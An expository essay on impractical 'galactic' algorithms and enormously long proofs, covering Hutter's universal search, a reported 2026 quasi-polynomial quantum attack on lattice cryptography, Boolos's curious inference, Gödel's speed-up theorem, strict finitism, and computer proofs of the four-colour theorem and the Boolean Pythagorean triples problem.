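Harvey and van der Hoeven's algorithm solves one problem, but in 2002 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a single algorithm for all well-defined problems. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved.

The user starts by supplying any program that solves the problem, however slowly. Hutter's algorithm then does three things at once:

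1. It goes through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each is a valid proof that some program always gives the same answers as the user's program within a stated time limit. Whenever it finds such a proof, it adds the program to a list.
2. It works out which program on the list has the lowest time limit for the current input.
3. It runs that program, and switches if a faster one turns up. This part gets most of the computer's time.

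Suppose someone gives the algorithm the school method of multiplication and two enormous numbers. It starts with the school method. After a very long time, it finds a proof that Schönhage and Strassen's program gives the same products faster, and switches to that program. Much later it switches to Harvey and van der Hoeven's program, and then perhaps to a better one that nobody has thought of.

The time it takes to reach a given proof doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. Growth rates ignore this fixed time because it is a negligible share of the total on large enough inputs, but in practice it is never negligible. If the shortest suitable proof is 1,000 bits long, the algorithm must first go through at least 2⁹⁹⁹ other strings. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 10²⁶⁵ times the age of the universe. And 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text, while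 a formal proof that even a simple sorting program is correct is many times longer.

Hutter's guarantee also leaves out programs that are fast but have no proof of correctness in the chosen formal system. This matters less than the waiting time, but it means that "fastest" here covers only programs with such a proof.

### Graph minors

A graph is a set of points, some of which have lines between them. One graph is a *minor* of another if deleting points and lines from the larger graph, and shrinking some of its lines until their two ends merge, can produce the smaller one. For any fixed small graph, there is a method that tests whether it is a minor of a graph with n points in at most a constant times n² steps, the same growth rate as school multiplication. But the constant depends on the small graph. When that graph has four points, the constant is greater than a tower 2^2^2^… with 65,536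 twos in it. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, and each further two raises 2 to the power of the previous number. Some small graphs have their own quick tests, which a programmer would use instead.

### The 2026 attack on lattice cryptography

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a galactic algorithm that worried people outside computer science. Its unreleased Claude models had found a way for a quantum computer to attack *lattice cryptography*, which protects data using grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers had chosen lattices because they expected them to resist attacks by quantum computers. One lattice standard, ML-KEM, already helps secure connections in most web browsers, and another, ML-DSA, is for digital signatures.

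A lattice system hides its secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 4 and 9, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Three times the first number plus five times the second is 57, which leaves a remainder of 6, but the system publishes 7. A few exact equations would be easy to solve. When every equation has a small error, combining the equations also combines the errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the errors soon become too large to recover the secret. To save space, ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't choose all the coefficients independently. Each block of 256 rows consists of shifted copies of its first row, with some signs changed, so 256 numbers replace 65,536. Anthropic's attack exploits this pattern, which the best practical attacks don't use.

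According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack takes about n to the power log n steps, where n is the size of a block and the number of blocks, k, is fixed. This formula omits a multiplier in the exponent that grows with k. Such *quasi-polynomial* growth is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than 2ⁿ.

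At n = 256, log n is 8, and 256⁸ is 2⁶⁴, which would be alarmingly few operations. But the hidden multiplier is enormous. CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Some accounts wrongly give this figure as a number of qubits, the memory units of a quantum computer, and some web copies have lost the superscript and misprint it as 21000.

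If the factors that the formula ignores are small, a running time of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps means the multiplier is about 16. The table below uses that value, which favours the attacker. It compares this attack with an older one that is assumed to take 2^(n/2) steps. That figure is invented, but at n = 256 it gives roughly the intended security of the smallest ML-KEM version.

| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
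|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

On these figures, the new attack wins at n = 8,192, where neither attack has any chance of finishing. Standard lattice schemes use n = 256, 512 or 1,024, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use 256 and add blocks for more security, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs. Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack handles added blocks.

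Anthropic tried to extend the attack into a practical threat and failed. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the company still ranks the two standards among the strongest available, but says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. That seems a fair reading. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will reduce the computation needed at sizes people use. Its estimate of that computation, made with the help of AI models, applies only to the current attack. In the same week, the US National Security Agency told organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, but Mowshowitz reports that other findings, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not published, prompted that warning.

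### How impractical algorithms become useful

Lipton defended galactic algorithms with an example much like the lattice attack. He argued that a factoring algorithm whose number of steps grew only as a fixed power of the input's length would change what people believe about factoring, even if the constant were too large for practical use. Cryptographers have good reason to care about an attack that shows a supposed obstacle doesn't exist, because they choose systems that must last for decades.

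In 2002, three Indian computer scientists published the AKS test, the first method that decides whether any number is prime without random choices or unproved assumptions, in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the number's length. Programmers don't use it, because tests that use random choices are much faster and can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. But it settled a question that mathematicians had been asking for decades. In 2020, another group improved the guarantee for finding a short round trip through a set of cities. The best earlier method guaranteed a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and the new one lowered that figure by about 10⁻³⁴ percent. The change is too small to matter in practice, but it was the first improvement in more than forty years.

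A method too slow to use can still lead to a practical one. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that messages can cross a noisy channel almost without error at any rate up to a fixed limit. His proof assigns a random string of bits to every possible message, and the receiver picks the message whose string is closest to what arrived. With 1,000-bit messages, the receiver would have to compare 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Engineers learned from the proof how well a code could do and spent decades looking for practical codes that came close.

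Robert Gallager found one in his doctoral thesis in 1960. His *low-density parity-check codes* add extra bits to a message so that many small groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. If noise flips a bit, every group that contains it has an odd number. A simple decoder finds the bit that belongs to the most odd groups, flips it back and repeats until all the groups are even. Better decoders pass probability estimates back and forth between bits and groups. Because each group is small, one round takes little computation, but a long message needs many rounds, and the computers of the 1960s were too slow. Engineers largely forgot the codes until other researchers rediscovered them in 1996, and Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use them.

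Faster hardware won't make every galactic algorithm practical. Gallager's codes became practical because the speedup they needed was one that engineers could plausibly achieve. Suppose a quantum computer could carry out 2⁸⁰ operations today, far beyond any existing machine, and doubled its speed every two years. It would still take 1,840 years to reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even if the laws of physics allowed it. The lattice attack and the new multiplication method can become practical only if somebody finds a better idea. People do find better ideas, as the step from 1,729 dimensions to nine shows, but nobody can predict them from the growth in computer speed.

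### Understanding an algorithm that nobody can run

Harvey and van der Hoeven's paper fills 55 journal pages. A mathematician who works through it can restate the main idea and say what would go wrong if part of it were missing. With 1,700 dimensions, the ratio between one level and the next would be slightly more than 1, and the proof would no longer limit the total. The same reader can see why nobody has transferred the method to polynomials over finite fields. The resampling step relies on which points are close together, and finite fields have no suitable notion of closeness. All this counts as understanding, even though no computer could produce the trace of a run on inputs large enough to need the algorithm.

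People can therefore understand an algorithm even when its trace is impossibly long. The proof explains what each step does for any input, so it covers every run. The reader misses only the particular products, which nobody could store.

Some galactic algorithms are harder to understand. In 1991 Bernard Chazelle proved that a computer can divide any polygon into triangles in a number of steps proportional to the number of corners. A computer could easily carry out the steps, but the algorithm is so complicated that programmers use simpler methods that are almost as fast.

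Hutter's search is short enough for a student to learn in an afternoon. She could then explain why it must eventually find a program close to the fastest, but not which program it would find for multiplication or what idea would make that program fast. To learn that, she would need the proof that the search would find. That proof might be as readable as Harvey and van der Hoeven's, or it might be billions of lines long with no shorter version in the formal system that the search uses.

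## A valid inference too long to write out

The same conclusion may take more symbols to prove in one formal system than there are atoms in the universe, but only about a page in another. *A curious inference* (Boolos, 1987) gives an example with only five premises.

### The premises and the conclusion

The premises concern a function f, which takes two numbers and gives a third, and a property D. Read as statements about the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, they are:

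1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has D, then x + 1 has D, for every x.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. It is easy to see that this follows, because f(5, 5) is a whole number and, by premises 4 and 5, every whole number has D.

The first three premises determine every value of f. For example, f(2, 2) equals f(1, f(2, 1)) by premise 3. Premise 1 makes f(2, 1) equal to 2, so f(2, 2) equals f(1, 2), which is f(1, 1) + 2, or 4, by premises 2 and 1. In general, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. Each function applies the one before it repeatedly, a construction that the mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann introduced in the 1920s.

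| Value | Size | Steps from 1 up to it |
|---|---|---|
| f(2, 2) | 4 | 3 |
| f(3, 3) | 16 | 15 |
| f(4, 3) | 65,536 | 65,535, or about 18 hours at one a second |
| f(4, 4) | a tower of 65,536 twos | one fewer than that |

The tower in the last row is the same one that appeared earlier in connection with graph minors. f(5, 5) is f(4, f(4, f(4, 4))), which is larger than the tower by more than any ordinary comparison can convey.

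### Why the first-order derivation is so long

In *first-order logic*, a sentence can be about every object or some object, but not about every set or property of objects. All five premises and the conclusion are first-order sentences, and the conclusion follows from the premises in first-order logic. The formal version doesn't assume that the objects are numbers. It replaces "+ 1" with a symbol s, for "the next one", and a derivation can use only the information about s, f and D in the premises.

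The obvious derivation uses premises 1 to 3 to write f(5, 5) as a 1 with a long row of s's in front, then applies premise 5 once for each s. If the derivation applies the premises only to particular numbers, it cannot skip any of these steps. Suppose it left out the step from 1,000 to 1,001. Everything it used would still be true if D meant "is at most 1,000", but f(5, 5) would not have D, so what it used cannot prove the conclusion. The same reasoning applies to every other step below f(5, 5).

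Mathematicians normally save work by proving a general lemma and using it many times. Logicians can convert any first-order proof with lemmas into one without them, but Pudlak (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that no fixed number of exponentials limits how much longer the proof becomes. The increase is at most roughly a tower of twos about as tall as the original proof is long. Even with lemmas, the derivation here is too long to write out, because one with fewer than f(4, 4) symbols would convert into a lemma-free derivation far shorter than f(5, 5), which is impossible.

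Boolos proved that any derivation in the textbook system he chose, including any lemmas, has at least f(4, 4) symbols. He called writing one out "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any conceivable creature or device. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), the lemma that would help is about all properties, so it cannot be stated in first-order logic.

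### The short proof

*Second-order logic* allows statements about all sets of objects. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and if, whenever it contains x, it also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then goes as follows:

1. N is itself inductive. Every inductive set contains 1, so N does too, and if x is in all of them, so is x + 1. N also lies inside every inductive set. So to show that all members of N have some property, it is enough to show that 1 has it and that x + 1 has it whenever x does.
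2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with D form an inductive set. Every member of N therefore has D.
3. Call n *safe* if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The number 1 is safe, because f(1, 1) is 2, which is in N, and each later value is two more than the one before.
4. If n is safe, so is n + 1. The starting value f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is in N. Now suppose f(n + 1, x) is in N. By premise 3, the next value is f(n, y), where y is that same member of N, and n is safe, so the next value is in N as well.
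5. Every member of N is therefore safe, including 5. Since 5 is also in N, f(5, 5) is in N, and by step 2 it has D.

Nobody has to work out f(5, 5), or even know that it is large. The same five steps would prove that f(1000, 1000) has D. They would also work if premise 2 added seven each time instead of two, but step 4 needs premise 3 to get from n to n + 1.

*Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) splits the argument into fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle verified quickly. Someone who knew only that Isabelle had verified the lemmas could be confident that f(5, 5) has D, but would not know that the same argument works for numbers other than 5.

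The proof is short because it uses the concept of the smallest inductive set, which Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind worked out in the nineteenth century. The same short argument works in ordinary set theory, a first-order theory that treats sets as objects, so second-order logic isn't strictly necessary. But set theory has axioms about which sets exist, and Boolos's five premises include no such axioms.

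### Shorter cases

Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, found cases in everyday reasoning that involve much smaller numbers than Boolos's example and so may seem less like a trick. If 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Stated in first-order logic without numbers or sets, this needs a separate variable for each person and each house, and Ketland estimated that the shortest derivation probably has more than 10⁸ symbols. His computer took 21 minutes to prove a version of the principle for n = 7. Even a statement about a large number can be very long in this form. A sentence meaning that Cambridge University Library has at least a million books would be about 10 kilometres long.

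At 10 bits per second and one bit per symbol, a person could read a derivation of 10⁸ symbols in about half a year of waking hours. Nobody would do that, because anyone who can count sees the answer immediately. Boolos concluded from his own example that, since people recognise so readily that the inference is valid, no standard first-order system can be a good model of how they do it.

### Giving a machine the concept

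In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues tried the inference on automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules. These provers could use higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, so the short proof was available to them in principle, but none found it unaided.

The researchers then added two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of "f(x, y) is in N", with no hint about how to use them. A prover called E found a proof in 13.8 seconds. Two others, Zipperposition and Leo-III, took 86 and 231 seconds. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E needed a fraction of a second, but none of the other provers succeeded within the five-minute limit. To the researchers' surprise, the provers derived the lemmas that Boolos had supplied by hand.

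The provers fail without the definitions because their designers mostly keep them from introducing new lemmas, to stop the search from growing too large. Benzmüller and colleagues think a general rule might fix this by introducing the matching notion of an inductive set whenever a problem defines a function step by step. In 2026, *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* still described such provers as needing a person to supply the definition. This is a weakness of one kind of program, and other AI systems do propose their own definitions.

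### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel had described the general phenomenon in 1936. He compared systems of arithmetic arranged in levels. The lowest, Peano arithmetic, covers whole numbers. The next adds sets of whole numbers, the one after that adds sets of those sets, and so on. Moving up a level makes new theorems provable, and Gödel stated that it also shortens infinitely many of the old proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

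More precisely, for any level and any computable function g, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements provable at that level have a shortest proof there of more than g(l) steps, where l is the number of steps in the statement's shortest proof one level up. For example, if g(l) is 2 to the power l and one of these statements has a shortest proof of 100 steps at the higher level, it needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps at the lower one. The function g could also be f(l, l).

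One family of examples consists of the statements "no proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic has fewer than n symbols", one for each n. The level above can prove that Peano arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 of any length, and the statement for each n follows in a few more lines. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that general fact, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but it can prove the statement for each particular n, in the worst case by checking every string of fewer than n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlak showed that the length of its shortest proofs grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. If n is an enormous number with a short name, such as f(4, 4), the statement is short but its proof in Peano arithmetic is far too long to write out.

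Gödel published no proof of the theorem, and *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) traces who later did. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved it with length measured in symbols. Gödel had counted steps, which is harder to handle because a single step can contain a formula of any size. Rohit Parikh in 1973 and Jan Krajíček in 1989 proved that version only for languages whose function symbols take one input, which excludes ordinary addition and multiplication. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, published the first known proof for arithmetic with both operations, 58 years after Gödel's announcement. He also proved the stronger result that, for some infinite families of statements, a fixed number of steps is enough to prove every member at the higher level, but no fixed number is enough at the lower level.

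### Whether "provable in principle" means anything here

Nobody has seen Boolos's first-order derivation, and nobody ever will. People believe it exists because of general reasoning about numbers, much like the reasoning in the short proof. *Strict finitists* accept only the numbers and proofs that people can produce in practice, so they would deny that the derivation exists. The logician Hao Wang called this view anthropologism. Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, who doubted that people could count to 10¹², tried to rebuild mathematics on it.

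Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, took strict finitism seriously because it resembled constructivism, which he found attractive. Constructivists hold that people learn what mathematical statements mean by learning to carry out constructions, so the meaning cannot go beyond what constructions could establish. But they allow constructions that are possible only in principle. Strict finitists can reply that nobody has ever learned anything from a construction too long to carry out.

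Dummett's objection was the argument, which he named after Wang, that people can count to any number because they can always count one further. Boolos's premises 4 and 5 have the same form. If D means "is a number a person could count to in practice", both premises seem true, yet nobody could count to f(5, 5).

A strict finitist can answer that the long chain of steps from 1 to f(5, 5) is not a proof, because nobody could follow it. Dummett replied that the same problem arises for chains that people can follow. Suppose a person could follow a proof of a million steps but not one of two million. Let "n is small" mean that a person could follow a proof of n + 1,000,000 steps. Zero is then small, and adding one step never seems to make a proof too long to follow. After a million steps, this reasoning concludes that 1,000,000 is small, which means that a person could follow a proof of two million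 steps. The conclusion is false, even though a person could follow the whole argument for it.

This argument is clever, but it works only if some number of steps is clearly manageable and twice that number clearly isn't. The borderline region may well be wider than a doubling, in which case a strict finitist can reject the starting assumption.

Dummett argued more generally that strict finitism is untenable because it relies on a kind of collection that cannot exist. Yessenin-Volpin had compared feasible numbers to the heartbeats of his childhood. If he was a child at one heartbeat, he was still a child at the next, so the series seems to have no last member, yet it certainly had fewer than 2.5 billion. But the same reasoning applies to a row of colour patches that changes from red to blue too gradually for anyone to tell neighbours apart, and Dummett accepted that words such as "red" therefore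 follow inconsistent rules. This is a serious drawback of his argument, since people use "red" successfully every day, and a strict finitist might hope to use "feasible" in the same way.

In *Strict Finitism Refuted?* (2007), Magidor disputes both that strict finitists are committed to such collections and that this commitment would be inconsistent by their own standards. *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism* (2019) accepts some but not all of her counterarguments.

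Parikh replied with a formal system in which the contradiction takes too long to derive. He added a property "feasible" to arithmetic, with axioms saying that zero is feasible, that sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, and that one particular enormous number is not. People who keep to short proofs never reach the contradiction.

A short proof can still show that a very large number is feasible. Products of feasible numbers are feasible, so the square of any feasible number is too. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) shows that short proofs that large numbers are feasible must contain loops of formulas that depend on one another. No fixed number of nested exponentials can bound how much longer a proof becomes when these loops are unrolled.

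One can also dispute whether Boolos's short proof works for a vague property. Step 2 treats the things with D as a definite set. Someone who thinks that "feasible" has no definite set of instances will reject that step, even if the rest of the proof is fine. The objection doesn't apply to a property with a definite boundary, such as "is a positive whole number".

The lack of a sharp boundary between feasible and infeasible proofs matters much less for the length of the derivation. People can disagree about whether a million-step proof is feasible, but a proof with f(4, 4) symbols is too long by any standard.

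### With the concept and without it

Egan claimed that with enough patience and a large enough notebook, people could understand anything an alien had to tell them. Boolos's inference supports part of this. A student can learn what an inductive set is in an afternoon, and she can then replace a derivation too long to write out with a one-page proof that she can restate, adapt and explain. The concept is also useful well beyond this problem. The experiment with theorem provers also supports this part of Egan's claim, because adding two definitions was enough for the provers to find a proof they had failed to find before.

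But extra patience and paper would barely help a reader who had the five premises and no notion of a set. This reader would need more paper than the universe could supply, and a billion times more time would not bring them noticeably closer to the end. If some or all humans could not acquire a concept that a superhuman system relied on, they would be in the same position, and being able to follow its reasoning in principle would help them little. Boolos's example cannot settle whether such concepts exist, since everyone who understands the example already has the concept it requires.

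The example is also unusually favourable, because Boolos already knew the concept and chose the premises to show how much it could shorten a proof. People who start from a long machine proof, for example of the Riemann hypothesis, would have to find out whether any comparable idea could shorten it.

No theorem guarantees that they will find one. Gödel's theorem shows that infinitely many statements have much shorter proofs at a higher level, but not that all do. Each higher level also has long proofs that can be shortened only by moving up again. Moving up requires stronger assumptions about which sets exist, which a cautious reader may not want to accept.

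Logicians can't usually rule out a short proof either. Pudlak notes that they can show a statement has only long proofs if the statement is artificial or the proof system is very weak. When he wrote, he considered it "a very distant goal" to show this for a theorem that mathematicians care about, such as the four-colour theorem, in the proof systems they use.

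## The four-colour theorem and a 200-terabyte proof

Boolos chose his premises so that one idea would shorten the proof, but nobody knows a short proof of the four-colour theorem, fifty years after it was first proved. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours, as long as each country is a single piece. Countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie guessed this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976, using 1,200 hours of computer time.

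### From Kempe's mistake to 1,482 cases

The proof grew out of a flawed one that the barrister Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Hoping to reach a contradiction, Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. As Appel and Haken explain, he correctly proved that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, then tried to show that the smallest five-colour map could not contain such a country.

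Suppose a map has a country with four neighbours, and every smaller map can be coloured with four colours. Shrink that country until it vanishes, colour the smaller map, and put the country back. If its neighbours use at most three colours, it can take a remaining one. Otherwise they are, say, red, blue, green and yellow in clockwise order. Follow every path from the red neighbour that passes only through red and green countries. If no path reaches the green neighbour, swap red and green in all the countries on those paths. The red neighbour turns green, which frees red for the country in the middle. If a path does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so the same swap works with blue and yellow.

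With five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps, and the first can spoil the second. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890.

Appel and Haken replaced the single country with five neighbours by a long list of larger groups of countries, called *configurations*. The list had to be *unavoidable*, so that any smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be *reducible*, which means that no smallest five-colour map can contain it, because swaps like Kempe's would turn a colouring of a smaller map into a colouring of the whole map. If a list meets both conditions, no five-colour map exists.

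To show that a list is unavoidable, they used a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had introduced. A country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k, so five neighbours give +1, six give 0 and seven give −1. The total over the whole map is always 12. A fixed rule then moves charge between neighbours without changing the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. Listing all the surroundings in which that can happen gives an unavoidable list.

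In Appel and Haken's simplest example, every country with five neighbours gives 1/5 to each neighbour that has seven or more. Kempe had already dealt with countries that have fewer than five. A country with five neighbours then keeps some charge only if one of its neighbours has five or six neighbours. A country with seven starts at −1, so it becomes positive only if it receives charge from at least six neighbours, and two of those must border each other. A country with eight receives at most 8/5, which is not enough to cancel its −2, and countries with more neighbours fall further short. Every such map therefore contains two bordering countries, one with five neighbours and the other with five or six.

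Neither pair is reducible, so this example does not prove the theorem. The real procedure needed 487 rules. Appel and Haken first had a computer carry out the discharging, and its strategies became cleverer than they expected, until it was "acting like a chess-playing machine". They later did the discharging by hand so they could change a rule wherever it failed. They made about 500 changes and analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods.

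Computers tested each configuration for reducibility by going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. Every extra country in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings. A ring of 14, the largest in the proof, has about 20 million cases, according to Gonthier (2008) in *Formal Proof*. A person who checked one case a second for sixteen hours a day would need almost a year for one configuration with a ring that size, and the final list had 1,482 configurations in all. The journal's referees checked the discharging from the authors' notes, but checked reducibility by running a separate program.

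### Tymoczko's argument

A proof is *surveyable* if a person can read it through and verify it as a whole. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof is not surveyable, and that accepting it changes what mathematics is. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his reasoning in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be convincing, surveyable and translatable into a formal system. The four-colour proof is convincing and can be formalised, but nobody could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust computers, and that trust rests on evidence about how machines behave. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first to be known *a posteriori*, from experience, and that mathematics now included experiments, with their risk of error.

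Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense if a student can't follow it, and so is a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. This is a good answer to the claim that the word "proof" has changed its meaning, but it doesn't explain how people know the theorem is true. That knowledge still depends on a machine having worked properly.

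Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computer calculations rest partly on experience but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on evidence that their arithmetic is usually right. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that someone who relies on a computer's report can still know the theorem *a priori*, that is, without evidence from experience. He holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that a source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it. They need eyesight to read the printout, just as they would to read a proof on paper, but eyesight doesn't justify the theorem in either case. If Burge is right, a priori knowledge can depend on machines that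 the knower has never inspected, so it differs less from experimental knowledge than Tymoczko assumed.

Long human proofs require trust as well. The classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors, and specialists closed a serious gap in it only in 2004, some twenty years after its announcement. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the four-colour proof, listeners over forty doubted that a computer proof could be correct, while those under forty doubted the 700 pages of hand calculation. The hand calculation did contain an error, which a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found in the 1980s and which Appel and Haken judged to be harmless.

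The need for trust therefore does not distinguish computer proofs from human ones. But some mathematician wrote and understood each page of the group classification, whereas nobody has read most of the reducibility calculations. That difference matters more for understanding than for certainty. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler, who calls a proof locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable.

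### A simpler proof and a formal one

In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) were more worried about the hand-checked part of the original proof than about its use of a computer. As far as they knew, no one had independently checked all of that part. They tried to read the original proof, soon gave up and spent a year making their own by the same general method. Their proof uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They wrote the argument for unavoidability in about 13,000 lines, in a form that a computer could check in 20 minutes. Checking reducibility took about three hours.

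The new proof removed the worry about a long hand calculation that nobody had verified, but readers still had to trust the programs, the compiler and the hardware. Robertson and colleagues argued that the same computer error was extremely unlikely to appear on every machine, and they wrote two independent programs to check reducibility. Gonthier answered that rerunning code is a weak test, because the most common cause of "computer" error is a programmer's mistake, which every run repeats.

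The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed a remedy in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He wanted to use the computer more, by writing a program and proving that the theorem is true if the program answers yes. In 2000, Gonthier set out to verify part of the 1996 code in this way, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). He succeeded, but then needed to know whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. The only way to find out was to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

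He proved that the checking program is right about any configuration, and Coq then runs the program, so the proof does not record 20 million separate steps for a ring of 14. The part that no human could survey was the easiest to formalise. It took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory that a textbook conveys with pictures took a few years.

A sceptic no longer has to trust the programmers' reasoning, but must still trust Coq's kernel and the computer, and read the theorem's statement. The statement in Gonthier's first version was hard to read because it relied on about 5,000 lines of technical definitions, so he proved a second version whose statement relies on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

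Formalisation also produced some new mathematics, including a simple test for whether a map can lie flat. But it did not give a short reason why four colours are enough. Robin Thomas, a co-author of the 1996 proof, wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Even the 32 rules are partly arbitrary, since he and his colleagues found most of them by trial and error and saw no pattern in them.

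Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, used only the simplest kind of reducibility and needed 2,822 configurations, so later work has not made the list of cases steadily shorter. In 2026 Carsten Thomassen, Mikkel Thorup and their colleagues proved a stronger result in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. Earlier proofs found one place in a map where the colouring could be reduced to a smaller problem. The new one shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map. A computer can therefore work on many of them at once and colour n countries in about n log n steps, compared with about n² for the 1996 method. The new proof still needs a computer to check its cases.

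People can prove slightly weaker results without a computer. A proof that five colours are enough fits on a page. *5-Coloring Planar Graphs with a Color Class of Order at Most |V|/6* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and Miyashita, 2025) shows, with a proof that people can check by hand, that the fifth colour is needed for at most a sixth of the countries. Such results give people reason to keep hoping for a short proof that four are enough. According to Viltovsky (2026), writing for the Russian site Lifehacker, Thorup calls that hope the "four-colour disease", the belief that such a simple statement must have a simple proof, and guesses that at least 1,000 mathematicians have had it.

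### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

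A smaller problem shows how such a proof works. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum x + y = z has all its numbers in one colour, where x and y may be equal. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. That makes 3 blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours exchanged. The task is therefore impossible, although it is easy for the numbers from 1 to 4.

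Every colour in that argument was forced. With Pythagorean triples, the forced colours soon run out, and the software must try red and blue separately. Heule and colleagues first made the problem smaller. If a number belongs to only one triple, it can always be given a colour that stops that triple from being all red or all blue, so they dropped the triple. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. They also fixed the colour of the number 2,520, which is in the most triples, because swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring. That left 2³⁷⁴⁴ possible colourings, a number with 1,128 digits.

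The program then split the problem into exactly a million parts. It picked a number whose colour would force the colours of many others, made one part for red and one for blue, and split each again in the same way. Each part took between 12 and 49 such choices. The program divided these parts further, into billions of pieces in all, and gave the pieces to a second program. Whenever the second program reached a contradiction, it identified the choices that caused it and added a rule to avoid repeating that combination. The whole search took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processors. With the standard method of choosing numbers, it would have taken about 300,000 processor-hours.

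A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that no colouring works for the first 7,825, the programs had to record every rule they added, in order. A checker takes each rule, assumes it is broken and follows the colours this forces until it reaches a contradiction. A few steps, such as fixing the colour of 2,520, need a different test. The record filled almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues checked all of it in about 16,000 processor-hours.

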